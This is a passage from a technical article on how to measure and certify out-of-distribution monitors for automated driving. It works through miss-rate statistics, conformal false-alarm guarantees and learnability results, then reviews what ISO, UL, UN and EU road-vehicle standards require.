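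The correlation can also change when a developer retrains the model. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) found in a simulation of automated driving that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the controller safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that a controller makes 100 hazardous errors and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10 accidents. If the retrained controller makes only 40 errors, but these are harder for the monitor to catch, the monitor might catch only 20, leaving 20 accidents.

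### A calculation for stop signs

Kläs and colleagues work through a similar calculation for a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. As an example target, they require 99.99% confidence that the network misses a stop sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of cases. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the network would have to miss fewer than 149. The table shows how the permitted miss rate in testing changes with each added consideration.

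| Consideration added | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|
| The car never leaves its ODD | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the ODD, and all of these count as failures | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of the network's failures inside the ODD | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of the uses outside the ODD | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

In this example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. The table lists only 30%, because 200 failures are too few to support a higher figure with 99.99% confidence. Wrong labels matter because Kläs and colleagues assume that each one hides a real failure.

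Kläs and colleagues give credit for the GPS check but none for advanced out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Without a representative sample of inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD), testers can compare detectors on particular datasets but can't determine an absolute detection rate. They still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence.

The worst-case assumption is strict. A standard could reasonably give credit for detecting declared kinds of OOD input, such as objects on the road, if the developer also estimates how often each kind occurs. The worst-case assumption would still apply to all other kinds.

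The calculation also combines several estimates, each of which could be wrong. If three estimates each hold with 95% confidence, one can be only 85% confident that all three hold. A standard should therefore set the confidence level for the final result.

### How many trials it takes

If a monitor's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, so

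*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A quick approximation is 3/*p*. For the invented car, the monitor would have to catch 598 hazardous errors in a row. Only one OOD encounter in ten leads to such an error, so that would take about 6,000 encounters, or 600,000 hours of driving. The developer would have to stage or simulate most of these encounters, and the result would apply only to the kinds the developer chose.

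A test that allows no misses will often reject a good monitor. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a miss rate of about 0.017%. A longer test can allow a few misses. One miss in 473 trials, or two in 628, also shows a miss rate below 1%. The tester must choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after each miss makes it easier for a poor monitor to pass.

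The same arithmetic applies to each cell of an ODD grid. The invented test set of 1,000 trips in the previous section had 12 combinations of weather, light and road. Even if every trip included one OOD object, only two cells would have the 299 trips needed to show a miss rate below 1%. In a cell with 30 trips, detecting every object shows only that the miss rate is below 9.5%. To show a miss rate below 1% in all 12 cells with 95% confidence overall, the developer would need about 546 trips in each.

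### Why video frames do not count as separate trials

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so each extra frame from the same encounter adds little evidence. For example, suppose a mattress is in view for 30 frames in each of ten encounters, and the monitor detects it in every frame. A developer might use these 300 frames to claim a miss rate below 1%, but that would overstate the evidence from ten encounters.

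In the extreme case, all 30 frames of an encounter give the same result. The test then has only ten independent trials, which show a miss rate below 26%. For weaker correlation, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n*ₑff = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of frames per encounter and *ρ* is the correlation between results within an encounter. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 19 independent trials.

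A standard should count encounters with out-of-distribution inputs and define in advance what it means to miss one, such as failing to raise an alert in time to stop. Encounters are not fully independent if a tester puts the same mattress on the same road ten times.

### Conformal p-values and false alarms

Testers can limit false alarms without knowing anything about OOD inputs. The usual method is a conformal p-value, which compares a new input's OOD score with the scores of familiar inputs:

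1. Train the detector and make no further changes to it.
2. Compute the scores of *n* other familiar inputs, the calibration set.
3. Compute the score of the new input, and count how many calibration scores are at least as extreme. Call this number *c*.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + *c*) / (*n* + 1), and flag the new input if *p* is no higher than the chosen false-alarm limit.

With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 1%, the monitor flags an input if (1 + *c*) / 1,000 is at most 0.01, where *c* is the number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one. The monitor therefore flags the input if *c* is at most nine.

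If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten most extreme, whatever detector produced the scores. Tied scores may lower this chance.

This argument requires the new input and the calibration inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but images from a winter drive are not exchangeable with calibration images taken in summer. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the method to covariate shift, but these extensions generally require an estimate of how the inputs have changed.

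With *n* calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a stricter false-alarm limit needs more calibration data. A limit of one false alarm an hour at ten frames a second requires at least 35,999 calibration inputs, and with that minimum the monitor could flag only inputs with a more extreme score than all of them.

The 1% limit also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a developer with an unlucky calibration set may have too many false alarms for as long as the system uses that set. With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% limit, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. It exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and exceeds 1.6% for about 5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the developer would have to flag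 an input only if at most four calibration scores are at least as extreme as that input's score, which would probably increase misses.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the theory with about 530,000 images of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measured the false-alarm rate each produced on the remaining images. The rates closely matched the predicted distribution. They propose versions of AUROC and FPR95 that allow for this variation, arguing that certification needs estimates that are conservative with high probability. Their correction deals with sampling error in the familiar data, but the tester still has to choose the OOD data.

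Another problem is that combining p-values can raise the false-alarm rate. A fleet operator testing for drift might combine thousands of them using Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, but they are not independent because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that with large samples, and three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of 20.5%.

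A guaranteed limit on false alarms does not limit how many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs a detector misses. For example, a detector that gives every input a random score can meet a 1% false-alarm limit by flagging 1% of all inputs, but it then misses 99% of OOD inputs. The conformal OOD detector *iDECODe* (2022) comes with a proof that its false-alarm probability stays below a chosen limit, but that proof does not limit misses either.

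### Attempts to guarantee the miss rate

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to guarantee a detection rate from unlabelled data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that, with a stated confidence, the error stays below a stated limit. Their method needs one sample of familiar inputs and a second, mixed sample in which at most a known share *α* of the inputs is OOD. If *F*₀, *Fₘ* and *Fₐ* are the cumulative distributions of scores for familiar, mixed and OOD inputs, then

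*Fₐ*(*x*) = (*Fₘ*(*x*) − (1 − *α*)*F*₀(*x*)) / *α*.

The tester can thus estimate the distribution of OOD scores without knowing which inputs are OOD, then set a threshold that catches, say, 95% of them. To guarantee with confidence 1 − *δ* that the true detection rate is no more than *ε* below that target, each sample needs

*n* > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − *δ*))) × (1/*ε*)² × ((2 − *α*)/*α*)².

With 95% confidence and *ε* = 0.05, the guaranteed detection rate is 90%. Each sample would need about 315,000 inputs if 10% of the mixed sample is OOD, 35 million if 1% is, and 3.5 billion if 0.1% is.

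The guarantee also assumes that future OOD inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. This may be reasonable for Liu and colleagues' example, a survey of freshwater insects that includes some unfamiliar species, but it's much less reasonable for a car, which may encounter a type of vehicle that didn't exist when the developer collected the sample.

Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, set out to limit the miss rate without any OOD data. They used 1,600 images from one stretch of road in the CARLA simulator, with good light and no rain, to train a variational autoencoder that represents each image as a point in a space of 16 variables. Their detector accepts an image if enough of 200 calibration images lie close to its point. They then drew *N* random points from the distribution that the autoencoder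 had learned and counted the number *r* that the detector rejected. With *L* = ln(1/*δ*), *r*′ = *r*(1 − *β*) and *β* = 0.0275, the detector's significance level, their bound is

*ε* = (*r*′ + *L* + √(*L*² + 2*r*′*L*)) / *N*.

In one run with 100,000 points and *δ* = 10⁻⁶, the detector rejected 4.30% of the points. The reported bound was 4.57%, close to the 4.54% that the formula gives. When the detector rejects no points, the bound is 1 − *δ*^(1/*N*), the same formula used to calculate the 299 trials.

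However, the points come from the familiar distribution, so the share the detector rejects is a false-alarm rate. Prashant and Easwaran say that sampling from the distribution of OOD data is infeasible, and restate the problem in terms of familiar data. A detector that rejected a random 4.3% of all inputs would get about the same bound but would miss 95.7% of OOD inputs.

Their validation doesn't fill this gap. The share of rejected points exceeded the bound in only 0.4% of 500 trials with *δ* = 0.05, but both the share and the bound describe data from the familiar distribution. They classify rain, low light and other stretches of road as OOD but report no miss rate for such images. The method also assumes that training data and data in service have the same distribution. A certification body should therefore treat the result as evidence only about false alarms.

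Guarantees are more realistic for specified changes to known images. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* presents Vood, a framework that offers robustness guarantees for OOD detectors under changes such as rotation and lighting. Such a guarantee could show that a detector still flags a particular picture of a mattress at any brightness within a stated range, but it would not cover a picture of a fallen ladder.

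### When OOD detection can be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 conference paper on whether any algorithm can reliably learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at the same rate for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

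"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection is not learnable if the distributions of familiar and OOD inputs can be any pair, including pairs that overlap. For example, suppose a few training images show stop signs covered in stickers. In one country, no unfamiliar sign looks like them, but in another, a common unfamiliar sign looks exactly the same. The training data are identical, so the algorithm produces the same detector for both countries, but the best detector for each is different.

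OOD detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this case, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because even a 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible values. Their theory is more encouraging for far-OOD images, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

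In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that these results are too pessimistic because the definition is too strict. Under uniform learnability, a developer can calculate a sufficient sample size in advance. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always finishes with an accurate detector, but the amount of data it needs depends on the unknown distribution. The table shows their results under several assumptions.

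| Assumption | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap wider than *τ* separates them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
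| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues and strengthens their negative result. The result in the second row has a simple explanation. If every OOD input is more than *τ* from every familiar one, a detector can accept any input within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take an enormous amount of data, since dividing each of 16 variables into ten steps gives 10¹⁶ cells.

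A developer can't confirm by testing that OOD inputs are far enough from familiar ones, because that claim covers inputs nobody has seen. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on a bus, for example, may well be too close to images of real pedestrians. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) says that no experiment can fully validate OOD detection, because the distribution of OOD inputs is unknowable in practice. Its own guarantee for variational autoencoders also depends on how far apart familiar and OOD inputs are.

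The negative results concern the worst case over a set of distributions. A particular monitor may still detect mattresses reliably, and a test with mattresses can measure how often it misses them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. But the results do rule out a certificate that covers every kind of OOD input, unless the developer states an assumption about what those inputs are like.

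### What supports each term of the calculation

A standard could require developers to state what kind of evidence supports each number in the accident calculation.

| Quantity | Best available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on familiar inputs | Calibration data exchangeable with data in service | Guaranteed with a stated confidence |
| Share of hazardous errors, for declared kinds of OOD input | Independent test encounters | Estimated for the declared set |
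| Miss rate among those errors | Independent test encounters | Estimated for the declared set |
| Fallback failure rate | Tests from declared speeds and conditions | Estimated for the declared set |
| Rate of OOD encounters | Fleet records and expert opinion | Partly a judgement |
| Share of hazardous errors from undeclared kinds of input | Fleet records and expert opinion | Mostly a judgement |
| Tolerable accident rate | Public and regulatory decision | A judgement |

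The share of errors from undeclared kinds of input can determine whether a system meets the acceptance threshold. Suppose the invented car's monitor catches all of 1,497 hazardous errors in a test, which shows a miss rate below 0.2% for the declared kinds. With a fallback that fails 0.5% of the time, the car fails to handle up to 0.7% of hazardous errors from those kinds. The worst-case assumption is that the monitor misses every error from undeclared kinds, so the car meets the threshold only if they cause at most 0.3% of all hazardous errors. More testing with the declared kinds can't show whether the share is that low.

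Fleet records can give a rough estimate of the chance that the next OOD encounter will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a fleet has logged 2,000 OOD encounters and six kinds appeared only once, the chance is about 0.3%. New kinds may account for a larger share of errors than of encounters. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides encounters into kinds, and it leaves out any encounter that nobody noticed.

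The tolerable accident rate affects the engineering as much as any measurement does. If regulators allowed one accident per million hours instead of one per 100,000, only 0.1% of hazardous errors could go unhandled. The hypothetical car would then need a better fallback, no matter how good its monitor was.

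## What road-vehicle standards and rules require

A carmaker will probably find no official figure to compare with its monitor's miss rate. The main road-vehicle standards require developers to analyse hazards, choose their own limits and argue that the vehicle meets them. UN and EU rules also require a description of the operational design domain (ODD) and a safe fallback, but they too set few numerical requirements for handling out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

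ISO's standards are voluntary, but some laws refer to them. ISO charges for the full text, so outsiders often rely on papers that quote it. One such paper for ISO 21448, the standard closest to the OOD problem, is *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), from the German Aerospace Center. It cites UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. A German ordinance on autonomous driving accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

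### ISO 26262: harm from faults

ISO 26262 deals with parts that don't meet their specification, such as a broken camera or a software bug that freezes the monitor. Developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control it. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be.

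A European car can misread a Chinese sign even when its camera is sharp and its network computes exactly what its training made it compute. ISO 26262 addresses faults, so it has little to offer on this kind of error, although it does apply to the computer that runs the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor. For that computer, it suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours at the strictest level. This target covers only hardware failures, so a monitor running on a computer that meets it could still miss every OOD input.

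### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448, released in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It describes how a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in the vehicle and leads to hazardous behaviour. For the European car, the insufficiency is a network that can only choose among European signs, the triggering condition is the Chinese sign, and the hazardous behaviour is driving at the wrong speed.

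Whether an input is a triggering condition depends on its consequences, not on whether it is OOD. Low sun may be a triggering condition because it blinds the camera, even if the perception system was trained on thousands of pictures of low sun. An unfamiliar sign is OOD, but it isn't a triggering condition if the car harmlessly ignores it.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers explore and test to find unknown hazardous scenarios, and they redesign the system or restrict its use to reduce the known ones. If a fleet car encounters a mattress for the first time and fails to slow down, that scenario moves from the unknown hazardous area to the known one. The Good–Turing method can give a rough estimate of how often the remaining unknown scenarios occur.

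Putze and colleagues went through the three clauses that govern risk evaluation and validation:

- Clause 6 asks for an initial risk evaluation. Severity and controllability count only as zero or not zero, and exposure doesn't count at all. Unless one of the two is zero, the developer must set an acceptance criterion, such as a positive risk balance or a risk as low as reasonably practicable.
- Clause 7 asks for a systematic analysis of insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The remaining risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users.
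- Clause 9 asks for validation targets, and for a strategy to show that the vehicle meets them.

The condition about specific road users matters for OOD inputs because a monitor might miss only 0.5% of unfamiliar objects overall but miss every child on a kind of scooter that the training data lacked. The monitor would meet an average limit of 0.5%, but the system would still fail Clause 7 once the developer knew about the scooters.

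None of the three clauses requires anyone to quantify risk. Putze and colleagues found that the binding "shall" statements appear only in the subsections on objectives and are abstract. A developer could apparently comply with a purely qualitative argument about out-of-distribution inputs.

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour" either, although the definitions of "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" depend on it. Putze and colleagues conclude that even SOTIF itself lacks a clear definition. They propose defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, including omissions such as failing to slow down. An assessor who counted only actions might overlook a monitor's missed detections, because a car that misses an OOD object usually keeps driving as before.

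### From an acceptance criterion to hours of driving

An informative annex, C.2, shows how a developer could derive a validation target. It starts from a tolerable rate of harm, *A*, and works back to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, *R*:

*A* = *R* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃.

*P*₁ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can cause harm, *P*₂ the probability that nobody manages to avoid the harm, and *P*₃ the probability that the harm is of the severity in question. The validation target for a confidence level *α* is then

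*τ* = −ln(1 − *α*) / *R*,

which is how long the vehicle must drive without showing the behaviour.

Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for a harmless object it doesn't recognise, such as a drifting plastic bag, and regulators tolerate one serious rear-end injury per million hours. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in 5% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 20% of the collisions cause a serious injury. Then one hard stop in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, so the car can brake this way up to once every 1,000 hours and stay within the limit. To show with 95% confidence that it does, the car must drive about 3,000 hours without a single such stop. If the developer counted injuries instead of stops, the car would have to drive about 3 million hours without causing one.

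This saving is the reason for the method. Putze and colleagues accept the general idea, but they find three mistakes in the annex that go beyond simplification.

The annex's probabilities leave out some of the conditions they should include. The annex makes the severity of harm depend only on whether someone could control the situation, but severity also depends on what the car did. A collision after hard braking on a motorway differs in severity from one in a car park.

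The annex also considers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same harm. If the car also brakes for imaginary stop signs and for shadows, the limit of one injury per million hours applies to all three behaviours combined. If that limit is divided equally, each behaviour would need about 9,000 hours without an occurrence.

The third mistake is to treat probabilities from field data as independent of the system. If a new route planner sends the car onto motorways more often, the share of stops with a vehicle close behind might rise from 5% to 10%. The validation target would then double, even though the perception software had not changed.

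Putze and colleagues propose a sum over every identified combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*:

*P*(harm) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*B*|*T*) × *P*(*E*|*B*,*T*) × *P*(harm|*E*,*B*,*T*).

OOD encounters fit this formula well. *P*(*T*) is how often the car meets a certain kind of OOD input, and *P*(*B*|*T*) is how often the model errs on such an input and neither the monitor nor the fallback prevents the behaviour. A SOTIF argument can therefore use a measured miss rate. However, the inequality holds only if all harm comes from combinations that someone has identified, so it leaves out the unknown hazardous area.

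### A proposal to use OOD detection as a release criterion

Henriksson, Ursing and others made an early attempt to fit OOD detection into this kind of process in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (REFSQ, 2023). They suggest measuring how often a vehicle meets novel inputs and using the result in three ways. During development, engineers could add novel samples to the training data and use them to help choose or extend the ODD. Before release, the measured frequency could serve as an acceptance criterion. On the road, a run of novel inputs could make the vehicle seek a minimal-risk condition, such as a standstill in a safe place.

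The second and third uses resemble what developers already do with logs and alerts. The first is more ambitious, but alert frequency is an unsafe criterion by itself. If a car meets ten unfamiliar objects in 1,000 km and its monitor misses nine, it logs only one. A better monitor would log all ten and make the same car look less ready. The criterion works only with a limit on the monitor's miss rate, measured on inputs the tester has labelled.

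### ISO/PAS 8800: safety of AI components

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a publicly available specification (PAS). It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. The full text costs 227 Swiss francs, and ISO's listing already marks it as due for revision.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) contains few hard limits. According to its free preview, AI applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics". The document instead focuses on principles for building an assurance argument, the central part of a safety case, for each project.

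Its table of contents covers much of what a standard for OOD metrics would need, but no heading mentions out-of-distribution inputs. One subclause covers the design of metrics, measurements and thresholds, and another covers the role of quantitative targets. The document has whole clauses on data and on measures during operation, including field data collection, retraining and re-approval. Annex H, which is informative and therefore not binding, covers typical performance metrics for machine learning.

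The scope includes AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the driving function. A monitor that uses a neural network would therefore need its own safety requirements, test data and assurance argument, in addition to those for the network it checks.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution, makes several binding requirements public by reproducing them. Developers must define the AI system's input space and report to the vehicle's safety team if the system meets its requirements in only part of that space. They must also analyse the datasets for gaps that could make the system unsafe. Every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, which the developer chooses.

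Test cases must adequately verify the safety requirements "within the specified input space of the AI system". A Chinese sign is outside the input space of a detector for British signs, so a developer could argue that this clause doesn't require testing the detector with one. However, another clause requires verification to give confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, and reading a Chinese sign as a British speed limit would seem to be one. An assessor could ask for OOD tests on that basis, but the clause doesn't specify how many or what kind.

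### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins, a safety researcher at York, applies the specification to a camera-based detector of traffic signs on British roads. His example begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this, the frame rate and the car's braking distance, the system's engineers derive three safety requirements:

- The detector shall find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
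- It shall not report a stop sign where none exists. The requirement attaches a probability of 99% per frame, presumably meaning that at least 99% of such frames must be free of false signs.
- It shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures show how a developer can turn a vehicle-level limit into one for a component, but a per-frame score can hide signs that the detector misses entirely. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s gets about 40 frames of a sign over the last 80 metres. Over 100 signs, a detector scores 95% whether it misses two frames of every sign, in which case the car still stops each time, or all 40 frames of five signs, in which case the car drives through five junctions. A few kinds of sign that were missing from training would produce the second pattern. The false-sign limit is also loose, since 1% of frames at that rate could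 mean 360 false stop signs an hour before any filtering.

Hawkins then combines the three safety requirements into one for the machine-learning component, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This metric summarises missed signs, false detections and how well the bounding boxes fit. He warns that the developer must justify why 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements. The component must meet this minimum across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

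Together these levels make 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. The example dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 sign classes, or roughly 30 per combination. If each class had to appear in every combination, the developer would need 74,304 images, more than the dataset contains. Some combinations are impossible, and Hawkins fills gaps in the weather data with synthetic images.

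The car is meant for British roads, but the images come from German roads and a different camera. Hawkins justifies the camera by its comparable performance and identical resolution, and the developers delete pictures of signs that British roads don't have. Checks like these cover only the differences that someone thought of, and would miss, for example, any effect of signs standing on the other side of the road. The deleted pictures would have made a convenient near-OOD test set, because the same camera took them on the same roads, but the use case doesn't test the detector on them.

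In the example, the step that prepares the images is the closest thing to an OOD monitor. It might reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, and a rejection could trigger a safe state. This resembles the runway monitor that Dario and colleagues built from simple image statistics. The example sets no limit on the step's misses or false alarms.

Independent staff assemble the verification data, and a tool called DeepCert measures how much artificial haze the detector can tolerate. The selected model keeps its mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The aim is to show that the detector detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins gives neither a human result nor a visibility in metres for that haze level, so nobody can tell whether 0.5 means light mist or dense fog. He suggests that engineers might restrict the system to a certain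 level of fog if the detector falls short. The car would then need to measure the fog and stop using the detector in time, and the accuracy of that measurement would need its own test.

### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems. It was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. ISO published it in 2025, again behind a paywall. According to ISO, Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. A developer would use the two together, with ISO/TS 5083 for the vehicle and ISO/PAS 8800 for the neural networks inside it.

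UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that addresses a long list of topics. Putze and colleagues find that ISO 21448 has few binding requirements by comparison. UL 4600 also calls for developers to define safety performance indicators and track them in service. One indicator could be the miss rate for OOD objects, with an alarm for the developer if it rose above the value assumed in the safety case. But UL 4600 sets no pass/fail level for any indicator, so two developers could satisfy it with different metrics and limits if each made a convincing argument.

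### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two parallel texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which takes effect through national law, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

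Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July under which the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. It therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

Until then, the main UN rule for automated driving is Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The regulation requires a lane-keeping system to recognise when it has to return control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. At 20 m/s, a car travels 200 metres in that time. The rule suits a boundary that the system can predict, such as the end of a motorway, but a mattress 40 metres ahead requires an emergency response.

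AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the new rules also cover vehicles with no user to take over. Such a vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The summary in *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists the manufacturer's other main duties, which are to run a safety management system, test in simulation and on tracks and real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service.

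Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, adds that manufacturers must describe the ODD, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. Sidley calls the general performance requirements qualitative. One of them is that the automated driving system (ADS) "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task.

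The two duties cover different OOD inputs. The ODD description can exclude dense fog, but it won't list a mattress on the road on a clear day. The duty to detect relevant objects covers the mattress because it isn't limited to objects in the network's training data. Read literally, this duty allows no misses, and no finite test can show that a system meets that standard. Its wording is qualitative, so an assessor has no acceptable miss rate to use instead.

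A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states more openly that assistance systems may fail to recognise some environmental conditions and that the driver stays in control. The regulation uses "shall" for requirements that the system must always meet, including in every relevant test, and "shall aim to" for those that circumstances may prevent it from meeting. An OOD standard could borrow this distinction by setting firm limits on missed detections for declared kinds of input, and by requiring developers to aim to detect the rest and report how they tried. In a car without a driver, however, nobody would be there to deal with the failures that "shall aim to" allows.

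### Comparing the car with a careful driver

The new UN rules set the overall level of safety at that of a competent and careful human driver. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and could use crash data, a model of a reference driver or a comparison of behaviour. The guidance would not treat any approach as better than another.

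Whether a manufacturer compares crash statistics or behaviour could decide the result for unfamiliar objects. Crash statistics rarely record whether an object was unfamiliar to a car's network, so a manufacturer can use them to compare total crashes but not OOD handling. To compare behaviour, it could present human drivers and cars with the same unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, at the same distance and measure which of them slow down in time. This would be much closer to an OOD metric, but the manufacturer would not have to run this test.

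Another proposal would list SAE's metrics for the dynamic driving task as a resource in the guidance. Those metrics exclude fallback, so they would not measure whether a car reached a safe state after detecting an OOD input.

When the UN texts give numbers, the numbers tend to describe the vehicle's movement. For example, a May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs put a deceleration of 4 m/s² next to fallback to a mitigated risk condition in a table of the draft GTR. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres and five seconds to stop. An engineer can work back from this to the latest useful alert, but not to an acceptable miss rate for the monitor.

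In-service reporting could eventually supply some of the missing data. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But SAE points out, in its rationale for a change to the guidance (as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs), that this duty doesn't cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. If 100 cars respond to OOD inputs by stopping and ten of them stop just beyond a blind bend, the fallback success rate as defined earlier is at most 90%, but manufacturers would have no failures to report under this item.

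GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to both texts. China's delegate has described a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions. The amendments or the Chinese regulation could introduce OOD tests, though neither plan mentions them.

### The EU's indicative accident rate

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, tests alone aren't enough because these systems are so complex. Manufacturers must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios over its lifetime. The regulation requires the system to recognise when the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD) no longer hold.

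It also suggests in a footnote that a manufacturer could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, an indicative rate based on current accident data. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the risk is reasonable. Demonstrating the indicative rate by driving alone would require about 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day.

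An accident rate like this can become an OOD requirement if the developer supplies the missing shares. Without a monitor, the hypothetical car from the accident calculation would have an accident every 1,000 hours. If one accident in 100 were fatal, that would mean one death per 100,000 hours. The monitor and fallback together could then leave only 1% of hazardous errors unhandled, assuming the whole allowance went to OOD inputs. If half went to other causes of death, the limit would be 0.5%. The regulation doesn't divide the allowance, so each manufacturer would have to choose a division and defend it.

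### The documents compared

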